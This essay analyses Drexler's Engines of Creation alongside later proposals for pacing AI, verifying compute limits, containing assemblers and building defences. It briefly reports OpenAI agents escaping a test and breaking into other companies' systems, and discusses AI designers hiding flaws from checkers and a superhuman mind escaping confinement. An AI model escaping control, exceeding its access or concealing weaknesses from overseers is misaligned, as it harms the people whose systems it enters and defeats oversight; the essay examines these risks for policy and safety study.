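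A lead may shrink just when it is needed most. Suppose a country is a year ahead of its rival and pauses to test its systems. The pause can last almost a year if the rival continues at its old pace, but only about five weeks if AI has made the rival's researchers ten times faster. A leader that wants to use its lead for caution should therefore do so early, or prevent its rival from getting the same acceleration.

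A large lead also alarms the country that is behind, as Drexler recognised when he rejected an all-out effort. He hoped to reduce the alarm by making the responsible institutions as open as possible, inviting the Soviets to take part, and promising not to threaten any government's control of its own territory. Other governments would find that promise hard to believe from a country about to become overwhelmingly strong.

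### The AI race of the 1980s

As evidence that a race had begun, Drexler pointed in chapter 5 to government programmes in Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States.

Japan's Fifth Generation project started in 1982 and cost about 54 billion yen (some $400 million) over ten years. Its planners wanted computers that would reason by logic and understand ordinary language. The engineers built prototypes with hundreds of processors, but cheap conventional workstations were improving so quickly that companies had little use for the new machines. In 1992 the Japanese government released the software for free.

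The American programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The vehicle could follow a road slowly but had trouble with shadows. DARPA cut back this part of the programme in the late 1980s and put more money into faster computers.

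The Soviet START project brought researchers together for three years starting in 1985. It produced a prototype workstation, Kronos, but no Soviet computer industry grew out of it, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The project's cost in dollars is hard to establish because the Soviet state set wages and prices.

These programmes support Drexler's view that governments would compete for AI, but none of them came close to general AI. Fear of the Japanese project had helped DARPA get its money from Congress, so the Americans were racing a rival they had overestimated. A government that overestimates its rivals will take unnecessary risks, so better information about what others are doing could slow a race even without a treaty.

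### Could inspectors find a secret AI project?

Drexler's second reason against a ban has unexpectedly weakened, because the most capable AI now depends on scarce equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

Suppose that training a leading model takes 10²⁷ calculations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, so finishing in 100 days would take about 290,000 of them. A hacker with 16 in a basement would need about 5,000 years. With cooling, the 290,000 chips would draw roughly 400 megawatts, as much as some 330,000 American homes. A data center that large is visible in satellite images, and the power company knows about it.

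People on both sides of the US-China competition treat chips as the main constraint. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor the United States could control. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, since export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. But CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes executives at two Chinese companies who agree. One of them, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that bans on chip shipments were the problem and that money never had been.

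Chips therefore resemble the isotopes that Drexler thought made nuclear weapons controllable. But enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while companies use the same AI chips to answer customers' questions and to train new models. An inspector who counts the chips in a building still doesn't know what they are calculating. Finding out requires access to a company's most valuable secrets, so Drexler's point about intimate inspection applies here too.

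Better software is a more serious problem. Suppose researchers keep cutting the computing power needed to train an equally capable model to a third each year, close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for language models. After ten years, the job that took 16 chips 5,000 years would take the same chips about a month. A lasting ban would have to cover research into better training methods as well as large data centres, and that research consists of ideas and fairly small experiments. A finished model is also just a file, so a thief can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

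So the second premise is false for the largest projects today but may become true again. Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on large training runs for some years, which is much more than Drexler expected.

His first premise is true but proves less than he thought. Laws often set limits where no natural dividing line exists, as speed limits do. Nuclear inspectors count uranium as highly enriched at 20%, although nothing special happens to the metal at that point. An arbitrary limit can work if everyone can measure it. Getting governments to agree on a number is harder, because each would benefit from a slightly higher one.

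### Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

The best-known reply to Drexler came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and came away feeling calm about the future. In 1999 a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he reread the book. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes his dismay at how little he had remembered of its long section on dangers. Joy quotes Drexler's passage on gray goo at length, so he documents his debt to Drexler for this part of his argument.

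Joy accepted the danger but found some of the book's safeguards naive. He thought an active shield might attack the living things it was meant to protect, as an immune system can attack the body. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He had genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in mind, and he expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030.

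Joy agreed with much of what Drexler had written about the obstacles. The new technologies don't divide neatly into civilian and military uses, and knowledge, unlike uranium, needs no mining and is easy to copy. Joy nevertheless called verification a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one". He proposed inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

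His main precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally in 1969, partly because weapons that took enormous effort to invent would be easy for others to copy. This is a good reply to Drexler's objection to local bans, which assumed that a country that stops merely lets others pass it. A leader's discoveries also help the countries behind it, so if rivals make progress mostly by copying, they will slow down when the leader does.

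The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The case shows that a state may cheat on a ban when it expects to get away with it, but it isn't evidence that inspection fails, because the convention had no inspectors.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that the question was how much to give up. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) argues that abandoning a whole field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed such a guideline, and it resembles the selective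 delay of chapter 12. Kurzweil's warning applies more strongly to biology, where a small laboratory can do a lot, than to AI projects that need 400 megawatts of power.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, questioned whether the technologies were as unstoppable as both Joy and his critics supposed. They gave examples of technologies that society slowed without a worldwide treaty. In 1974 nuclear experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. The spread of genetically modified food seemed just as certain until protesters, regulators and shoppers turned against it. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the corn turned up in other crops.

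These examples disprove the idea that people always build whatever they can. But Drexler's argument is about technologies that determine which side wins. A country that does without nuclear power or modified corn loses some money but isn't left at its neighbours' mercy. The number of nuclear weapons in the world kept growing for years after orders for American nuclear power plants had stopped. Brown and Duguid were also too relaxed about AI, which they thought was almost as far as ever from the language skills of a five-year-old.

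### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The most ambitious recent proposals would stop AI short of superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for an international prohibition on developing it. According to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*, the ban would last until the public approved of the work and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The signatories include religious and cultural figures as well as scientists.

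AI safety researchers have also drafted the text of a treaty. They concede that it would give up some useful AI and the American lead, and expose secrets to inspectors, but they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. Nobody can measure superintelligence before someone builds it, so a workable treaty would have to limit something measurable that comes earlier, such as the computing power used in training.

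Employees of the leading AI companies asked for less in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they wanted the ability to slow the research, not a pause.

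The letter describes competition much as chapter 12 does, with every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Unlike Drexler, the signatories treat verification as an engineering problem that still has to be solved. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it anticipates a time when the world will need to pace AI.

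Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a standard puzzle in game theory. For example, two companies might get 3 points each if both slow down and 1 each if both race, while a company that races alone gets 4 and one that slows alone gets 0. Racing then earns a company more points whatever the other does. Drexler saw states as being in roughly the same position.

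The result changes if racing is also dangerous to the winner. Let *p* be the probability that a race ends in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *p*), which is less than 3 if *p* is above one quarter. In that case, each company would rather slow down if it knew the other was doing the same. Reliable inspection might then be enough to sustain an agreement, whereas at lower values of *p* the companies would also need penalties for cheating. People who disagree about whether a slowdown is possible may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

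Some politicians want AI companies to agree on a pace of development without waiting for a law. In September, a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the leading laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the most detailed proposal from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His September plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would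 try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

The evaluators carry out a version of the intimate inspection that Drexler thought a treaty would require. But Anthropic accepted them voluntarily, and a Chinese or American military laboratory would be much less likely to do so.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He outlined a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to improve the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

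If a company finished a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep the latest one out of such research about 12% of the time, and the legal wait would keep it out 50% to 75% of the time. The company could still use older models, so either wait would slow research by less than these percentages.

Amodei's plan is the closest of these to Drexler's chapter 12. He wants the democracies to keep a lead, protect it with export controls on chips, and use some of it to proceed more cautiously. Drexler had no equivalent of these controls, which partly answer his objection that restraint at home lets a repressive state get ahead. The resemblance isn't evidence that Drexler influenced Amodei, because concern about authoritarian rivals is common in American policy and Amodei doesn't cite Drexler for it.

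After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into other companies' systems, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to strengthen its defences, Axios reported. Drexler's selective delay had the same purpose.

| Proposal | Is there a usable line? | Can anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | No | No, by ordinary inspection |
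| Joy, 2000 | Yes, around the most dangerous research | Yes, with great difficulty |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Yes, at superintelligence | It would have to be possible |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Left open | Not yet, but new tools could help |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes, through tests and waiting periods | Yes inside companies, less surely between rival states |

None of the recent proposals fully accepts Drexler's two premises, although Amodei shares his conclusion that a complete halt is infeasible. The proposals' supporters still have to persuade governments. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes Amodei's ideas as poorly received outside his company.

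In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting its current leader write the rules. He thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. This is a good answer to the claim that companies can't be slowed, but a weaker one to Drexler, whose main worry was a rival state that no democratic legislature can regulate.

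## Containing the first assemblers and building defences

Drexler thought nobody could stop research on assemblers, so he also planned what the first group to build one should do. In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, he proposes that the group make its replicators harmless, share their benefits without sharing the machinery, and keep its methods secret. The group would use the time gained to build automated defences.

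### The leading force and its head start

Drexler uses "the leading force" to mean whichever organisation or group of states develops assemblers first. He expected governments to control it, since assemblers would matter so much in war. He asks readers to pretend that "we (the good guys, attempting to be wise)" decide its policy, so the plan assumes that the right side gets assemblers first. In chapter 12, he argues that the democracies together were already the leading force, because they led in software and biotechnology.

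Drexler expected the leading force to gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage". Machines that copy themselves could turn a small stock of equipment into an enormous one within days. Engineers would already have designs ready to build, and automated engineering systems would improve them much faster than a rival's staff could. A country only months away from its own first assembler might therefore face more and better weapons than its factories could make in decades. The advantage would be temporary because other countries would eventually make the same breakthrough.

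The leading force would need this time because attackers would start with an advantage. Drexler writes that dangerous replicators will be far simpler to design than systems that can stop them, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system". A bacterium is a single cell, while a person's immune system has well over a trillion, which have to recognise unfamiliar invaders without attacking the body's own cells. Even if the leading force prepared its designs in advance, there would probably be a period when someone could build a dangerous replicator and nobody could reliably stop it. Most of the plan is about getting through that period.

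### Replicators that cannot spread or evolve

The simplest precaution is to keep early replicators behind several walls or in a laboratory in space. Drexler thought this would be easy, because simple replicators would have no intelligence and nobody would have designed them to escape.

Engineers could also give replicators a counter that stops them after a fixed number of generations. With a limit of 20 generations, one machine could become about a million before copying stopped. Engineers could make replicators unable to survive outside a laboratory by having them depend on an artificial "vitamin" or on strange conditions found only there. In 2015, two American teams tested the vitamin idea in living things by altering gut bacteria to need a synthetic amino acid. They found no survivors among hundreds of billions of cells deprived of it.

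To keep replicators from evolving, Drexler would give each one several copies of its instructions and a way to repair damaged copies. Each replicator would stop working long before errors could build up. He adds that most computer programs fail when changed at random, so they cannot improve by small steps as living things do. He names EURISKO as an exception, but even there Lenat struggled to make random edits useful. If useful variation is hard to arrange on purpose, engineers who don't want it can probably avoid it.

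These precautions are convincing against accidents, but they don't protect against someone who steals an assembler and removes the safeguards. Drexler calls theft the greater problem because it involves intelligent opponents.

### Limited assemblers

Drexler's first answer to theft is to give people most of what they would want from an assembler. A limited assembler makes only the products in its program, such as houses, computers or toothbrushes. It can't copy itself, or can do so only a fixed number of times, and nobody could reprogram it without special tools built by assemblers. These machines won't make weapons if none of them has a program for it. Cheap goods would also leave other groups with less reason to develop their own assemblers.

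Manufacturers have locked phones and game consoles against unauthorised programs for decades, and owners have broken many of the locks. Assemblers could have much better physical protection, but billions of people would have one, and a single broken lock might be enough. Someone would also have to check whether apparently harmless products could be combined into something dangerous.

### The sealed assembler laboratory

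Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers that they could program freely. For them, Drexler designed a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb, which plugs into a computer. The user steers a simulated robot arm on the screen, and the laboratory's own computer moves a real arm to match. The experiments take place inside a ball at the end of the device, which has these layers, from the outside in:

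1. sensors that detect any attempt to puncture or remove the surface
2. a thick shell of diamond composite, built to withstand great pressure from inside
3. heat insulation
4. a demolition charge the size of a peppercorn, made of tiny blocks of metal and oxidiser with electrical igniters
5. a smaller composite shell
6. more sensors, which can also set off the charge
7. the work space, no wider than a human hair.

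If anything breaks through from either side, the charge burns in a fraction of a second and heats the interior almost to the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,500°C. No known material stays solid much above 4,000°C. The outer shell contains the blast.

Drexler says the work space has room for millions of assemblers. This is about right, since a solid ball of carbon 50 microns across contains roughly 10¹⁶ atoms, enough for ten million of his billion-atom replicators. He imagines children using these laboratories as construction sets and engineers using them to test even "voracious replicators". After a public safety review, limited assemblers could make the useful inventions for everyone.

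The weakness of the sealed laboratory is that it must let information out for anyone to learn from it, and that information could include the design for a dangerous replicator. A malicious user could perfect a design inside, save it and wait for an unrestricted assembler. Millions of these laboratories might therefore speed up both defence and attack. Drexler reasonably relies on most users being well-meaning, but the comparison between a bacterium and the immune system suggests that a few attackers could need to do much less work than all the defenders.

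### Hiding how the first assemblers were made

Drexler also suggests that the leading force "burn the bridge" between ordinary technology and assemblers. If designed proteins built the first crude assemblers, better assemblers would soon make those proteins obsolete. The leading force could then destroy the protein designs without slowing its own work, and a rival would have to reinvent them. The leading force could also divide the project so that nobody knew more than a small part of it.

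This kind of secrecy is easier than hiding the whole project, which Drexler thought the democracies couldn't do. But news that assemblers worked would itself help rivals, because they would know the effort was worthwhile. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the Americans, with help from spies inside the American project, which had also been divided into compartments. Protein design has become a large public field since Drexler wrote, and much of its software is free to download, so fewer of the early steps would remain secret.

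Drexler calls these measures delaying tactics. Stopping independent development forever would take policing "on a totalitarian scale", which he considers about as dangerous as the replicators. He concludes that people will eventually have to live in a world where someone has untrustworthy replicators.

### Active shields

An active shield is an automated defence that stops dangerous replicators or weapons and cannot itself be used to attack. Drexler's main example is a population of tiny machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy germs. He prefers this to a wall because a wall fails completely once something gets through it.

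In chapter 12, Drexler applies the idea to nuclear missiles. A system in space could watch for launches and fire only when it detected about a thousand missiles at once. It could not shoot down a few satellites or blockade a country, and its builders could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. It would operate without daily orders from a general. He compares it to a sea or a mountain range, which protects the countries on both sides. Foreign inspectors could examine the important parts to confirm what the system would not do, and he thought they could do so without learning how to build one.

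Drexler would develop shields against replicators through a contest. Engineers, hobbyists and automated engineering systems would pit attackers against defenders inside sealed laboratories, much as the fleets designed by Lenat's EURISKO program had fought in simulations. The best shields would later be tested in Earthlike environments in space. But EURISKO's fleets won by exploiting the rules of their game, and a shield could similarly win thousands of battles in a space the width of a hair by relying on conditions that exist only there.

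Drexler gives two reasons to think that shields can work. Cells, bodies and societies have long defended themselves against invaders, and a defender has home advantages such as prepared positions, local knowledge and plentiful supplies. But natural defences allow terrible losses, such as the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people. Europe recovered because the rest survived, whereas a shield that failed against replicators able to consume the biosphere might not get a second chance. The home advantages also help only a defence that is already in place, and the problem in chapter 11 is how to survive until then.

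### What a year's lead would be worth

Drexler relies on automated engineers to overcome this difficulty. If they work a million times faster than people and the leading force can use them for a year, it can build shields based on "a million years' worth of engineering advance". The shields could then be vastly more complicated than the weapons and still be ready in time.

A simple formula shows what this answer requires. Suppose a shield needs *D* more years of design work than a dangerous replicator, automated engineers work *s* times as fast as people, and testing and installing the shield take *T* years. If both efforts start together at the same speed, the dangerous period lasts *D*/*s* + *T* years. If *D* is 1,000, the extra design work takes about nine hours when *s* is a million and a century when *s* is ten.

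Faster design does not shorten *T*. Tests in a space habitat would have to last long enough for plants to grow and replicators to spread, and the leading force would have to install a shield everywhere on Earth. Assemblers might install it quickly, but releasing billions of tiny machines after a few weeks of tests would be another large risk. A year's lead is enough if *T* is six months, but if *T* is five years, the leading force has to hold back every rival for four more years, by agreement or by force.

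The leading force also has to know when the shield is good enough. Drexler hopes that such fast engineers could explore "the limits of the possible" and prepare for every threat that physics allows. But the number of possible attackers grows too fast for engineers to test each one, even with a million years of work. They would need a general reason why no attacker could succeed, and Drexler doesn't give one.

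### Trusting the machines that design the shield

In chapter 11, Drexler treats advanced AI as one of the dangers people need protection from, but his plan depends on advanced AI to design that protection. The leading force would therefore have to rely on powerful AI before it had a defence against AI it could not trust.

Human review could not remove the problem. A thousand people checking the designs for the year would each have to review a thousand years' worth of engineering. They would need help from AI, which they would also have to trust.

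The contests partly solve this problem, since a shield that defeats every attacker has shown some merit whoever designed it. But an AI system whose goals favoured the shield's failure could leave a weakness that appeared only after installation, and the systems looking for weaknesses might miss it or conceal it. Drexler's separate proposal for AI systems that check one another would help if those systems didn't share blind spots.

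The plan therefore assumes a good deal about the trustworthiness of AI in advance, although less than it first appears to. The leading force needs design systems that won't deliberately hide flaws, or checks that would find the flaws if they did, but it doesn't need AI that it could trust to govern. Drexler gives no test for deciding when the leading force has either one, and if it feared losing its head start, it would be tempted to decide too soon that it does.

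The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that people could use such systems safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he credited *Engines of Creation* with "spectacular insight about how far technical improvement may go" and agreed with Drexler that superhuman intelligence was near and dangerous. By Vinge's account, Drexler argued that physical confinement or built-in rules would let people examine and use its results safely. Vinge considered confinement "intrinsically impractical". He argued that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to find a way out during their first few minutes of watching it. He also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a system much less capable, so competitors would prefer less restricted ones.

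Vinge's objection doesn't undermine the sealed laboratory's original purpose of containing replicators, because a mindless replicator can't use the information that leaves the laboratory. A superhuman mind might need only information to escape, and people would have built it to get information from it. The argument is weaker against a system that does one narrow task and has no wish to leave, but Vinge was writing about minds that surpass people generally. He also thought most discussions, including his own example, underestimated the problem by imagining only a faster human mind.

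### Bostrom on getting the order right

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) takes up the problem of surviving until a shield is ready. The paper covers dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and Bostrom ranks the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction. Like Drexler, he thinks a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a defence. He therefore expects "a period of vulnerability", during which he says the technology must stay out of the wrong hands.

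In this part of the paper, Bostrom cites *Engines of Creation* for the term "active shield" and for the difficulty of regulating a technology that needs no rare isotopes or large factories. He also cites it, along with other works, for the view that accidents are a smaller worry than malice. His precautions against accidents, which include making replicators depend on a rare chemical and designing them to fail if they mutate, resemble those in chapter 11 of the book, but he cites guidelines from Drexler's Foresight Institute for them.

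Bostrom's general policy is "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. For example, vaccines should come before engineered viruses, and defences against replicators should come before many groups can build replicators. Drexler's selective delay has much the same purpose. Bostrom doesn't cite the book for this policy, so the similarity is only a parallel, although his paper borrows several related ideas from the book.

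Bostrom also applies the policy to the order in which AI and nanotechnology arrive. He would prefer to get superintelligence first, because it would shorten the dangerous period by designing defences faster, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In the formula above, this amounts to raising *s* before anyone builds a dangerous replicator. The argument is sound if people survive the arrival of superintelligence, which he lists as another possible cause of extinction. He answers that people will have to face that danger eventually. But they might be better prepared for it if superintelligence arrived later.

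Bostrom imagines that one laboratory has built an assembler, others are about to follow and no defence exists. He argues that responsible countries should then form a coalition to monitor assemblers and limit their use, press the rest to join and, as a last resort, attack a country that refuses. Drexler had said that the leading force would probably use its strength to stop opponents from catching up, and Bostrom treats doing so as a duty. The danger is that a government might wrongly convince itself that it faced such an emergency.

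Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version without a leading force in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". He wants people to build technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and calls the approach d/acc, for defensive acceleration. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free. This recalls Drexler's mountain range, though the comparison is an obvious one. Buterin also wants the technologies to spread power, while Drexler's plan concentrates it, at least until the shields are ready. Buterin's approach suits dangers that develop gradually, since many people can add defences along the way, but it helps less against a weapon that appears suddenly and needs to succeed only once.

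### Gubrud's objection that assemblers would upset the military balance

Both Drexler's plan and Bostrom's emergency depend on someone being clearly ahead, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland doubted would happen. His paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) argues that work leading to assemblers was already under way in many countries. Even a few years' lead would be extremely expensive, and a government would be unlikely to pay for it while most people remained sceptical. If one country did get ahead, nuclear weapons would still deter it from disarming the others, and leaders of a democracy would be reluctant to start an unprovoked war. Gubrud therefore thought it most likely that several powers would get assemblers at about the same time.

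He expected the result to be dangerously unstable. In an arms race, each generation of replicators that a country missed would roughly halve its weapons relative to its rival's. If replicators took 15 minutes to copy themselves, starting an hour late would put it behind by a factor of 16, so each side would want to start first. A crisis would be unstable too, because rival machines would be mixed together in the oceans and in space. Whoever struck first could hit everything almost at once, and the closer the machines were, the less time the victim would have to respond.

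Gubrud's argument doesn't depend on assemblers, because he points out that if AI could do every job in mining, manufacturing and war, ordinary factories could also build more factories without human workers, though more slowly. He called such AI "artificial general intelligence", in what appears to be the first use of the term. He cites *Engines of Creation* for assemblers, so that part of his argument is a documented borrowing, but he uses it to argue against the book's strategy.

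His objection also applies to active shields, because even a purely defensive system can threaten a country that relies on retaliation for its safety. He warns that if a nuclear power built shelters for its whole population and enough interceptors to stop most missiles, its rivals would be alarmed, because they could no longer deter it. Drexler's shield in space was meant to avoid this by protecting both sides equally, and he was willing to build it jointly. This is a good answer if the other side believes it, but Drexler also wanted the democracies to keep their lead, and a rival would have reason to wonder what else they were building.

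Gubrud wanted "an integrated international security system" to replace opposing national armies. As a start, countries could promise not to mass-produce weapons and let others monitor them. He thought this would be much easier to check than a ban on assemblers, since a huge arsenal is hard to hide. Such monitoring would not catch one person with a single dangerous replicator. Drexler's shields were meant for that threat, so a complete plan would need both the monitoring and the shields.

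### Attack and defence in software

Nobody can yet test replicators against shields, but attackers and defenders in computer security already use AI. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix many, which is somewhat like the imbalance between the bacterium and the immune system.

AI has become very good at finding software flaws. Language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In about six months, the company's models found more than 29,000 possible flaws in important open-source programs, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them.

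Fixing them has been slower still. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners look for flaws in critical software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings in the project's public record, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

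These figures exaggerate the gap, partly because many of the findings had never reached the volunteers and companies that maintain the software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that maintainers had received another 4,866 besides the 217, which would put the share fixed at about 4%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair flaws in their own products without listing them in the public record. Some findings are mistaken or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities.

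Even with these corrections, finding flaws has clearly outpaced fixing them. Most of the delay is *T* in the formula, the time people take to confirm a flaw, write a safe repair and install it. AI can help with each step, but so far it has increased the work faster than the capacity to finish it. Drexler's leading force could have the same problem if its automated engineers produced warnings and designs faster than anyone could act on them.

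The damage has been limited. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. A flaw that a defender finds first isn't an attack. Defenders also have some of the home advantages Drexler described, since they can search their own code before releasing it. But software can survive many small failures, whereas a single replicator that got past a shield could keep multiplying.

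Machine-checked proof is a more promising defence, because it can rule out a whole class of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. One property is that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. In some cases, Claude first had to repair bugs that people had missed for years. Proofs of this kind used to be so laborious that verifying seL4, a small but critical part of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

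The work also bears on whether people can use machines they don't trust. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports an average of about 1.5 million lines of proof per library. That is too much for anyone to read in full, but a much smaller program checks every step and should reject the proof if Claude made a mistake or tried to cheat. People would need to trust an automated engineer far less if it had to prove its designs safe than if they had to take its word for it.

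However, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only a particular model of the program and a particular specification, the exact statement of what the program must do. They think writing these correctly has become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proving. Keles (2026) similarly warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs. For example, a library that never makes a memory error could still send a password to the wrong person.

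An active shield would be much harder to specify. Its designers would have to define a dangerous replicator precisely enough to include every one that an enemy might invent and exclude every living thing and useful machine. They would also need a model of the natural world in which the shield had to work. Programmers can know exactly what a program's instructions are because people wrote both the program and the rules of the computer that runs it, but nobody has written a comparable description of a forest or a human body.
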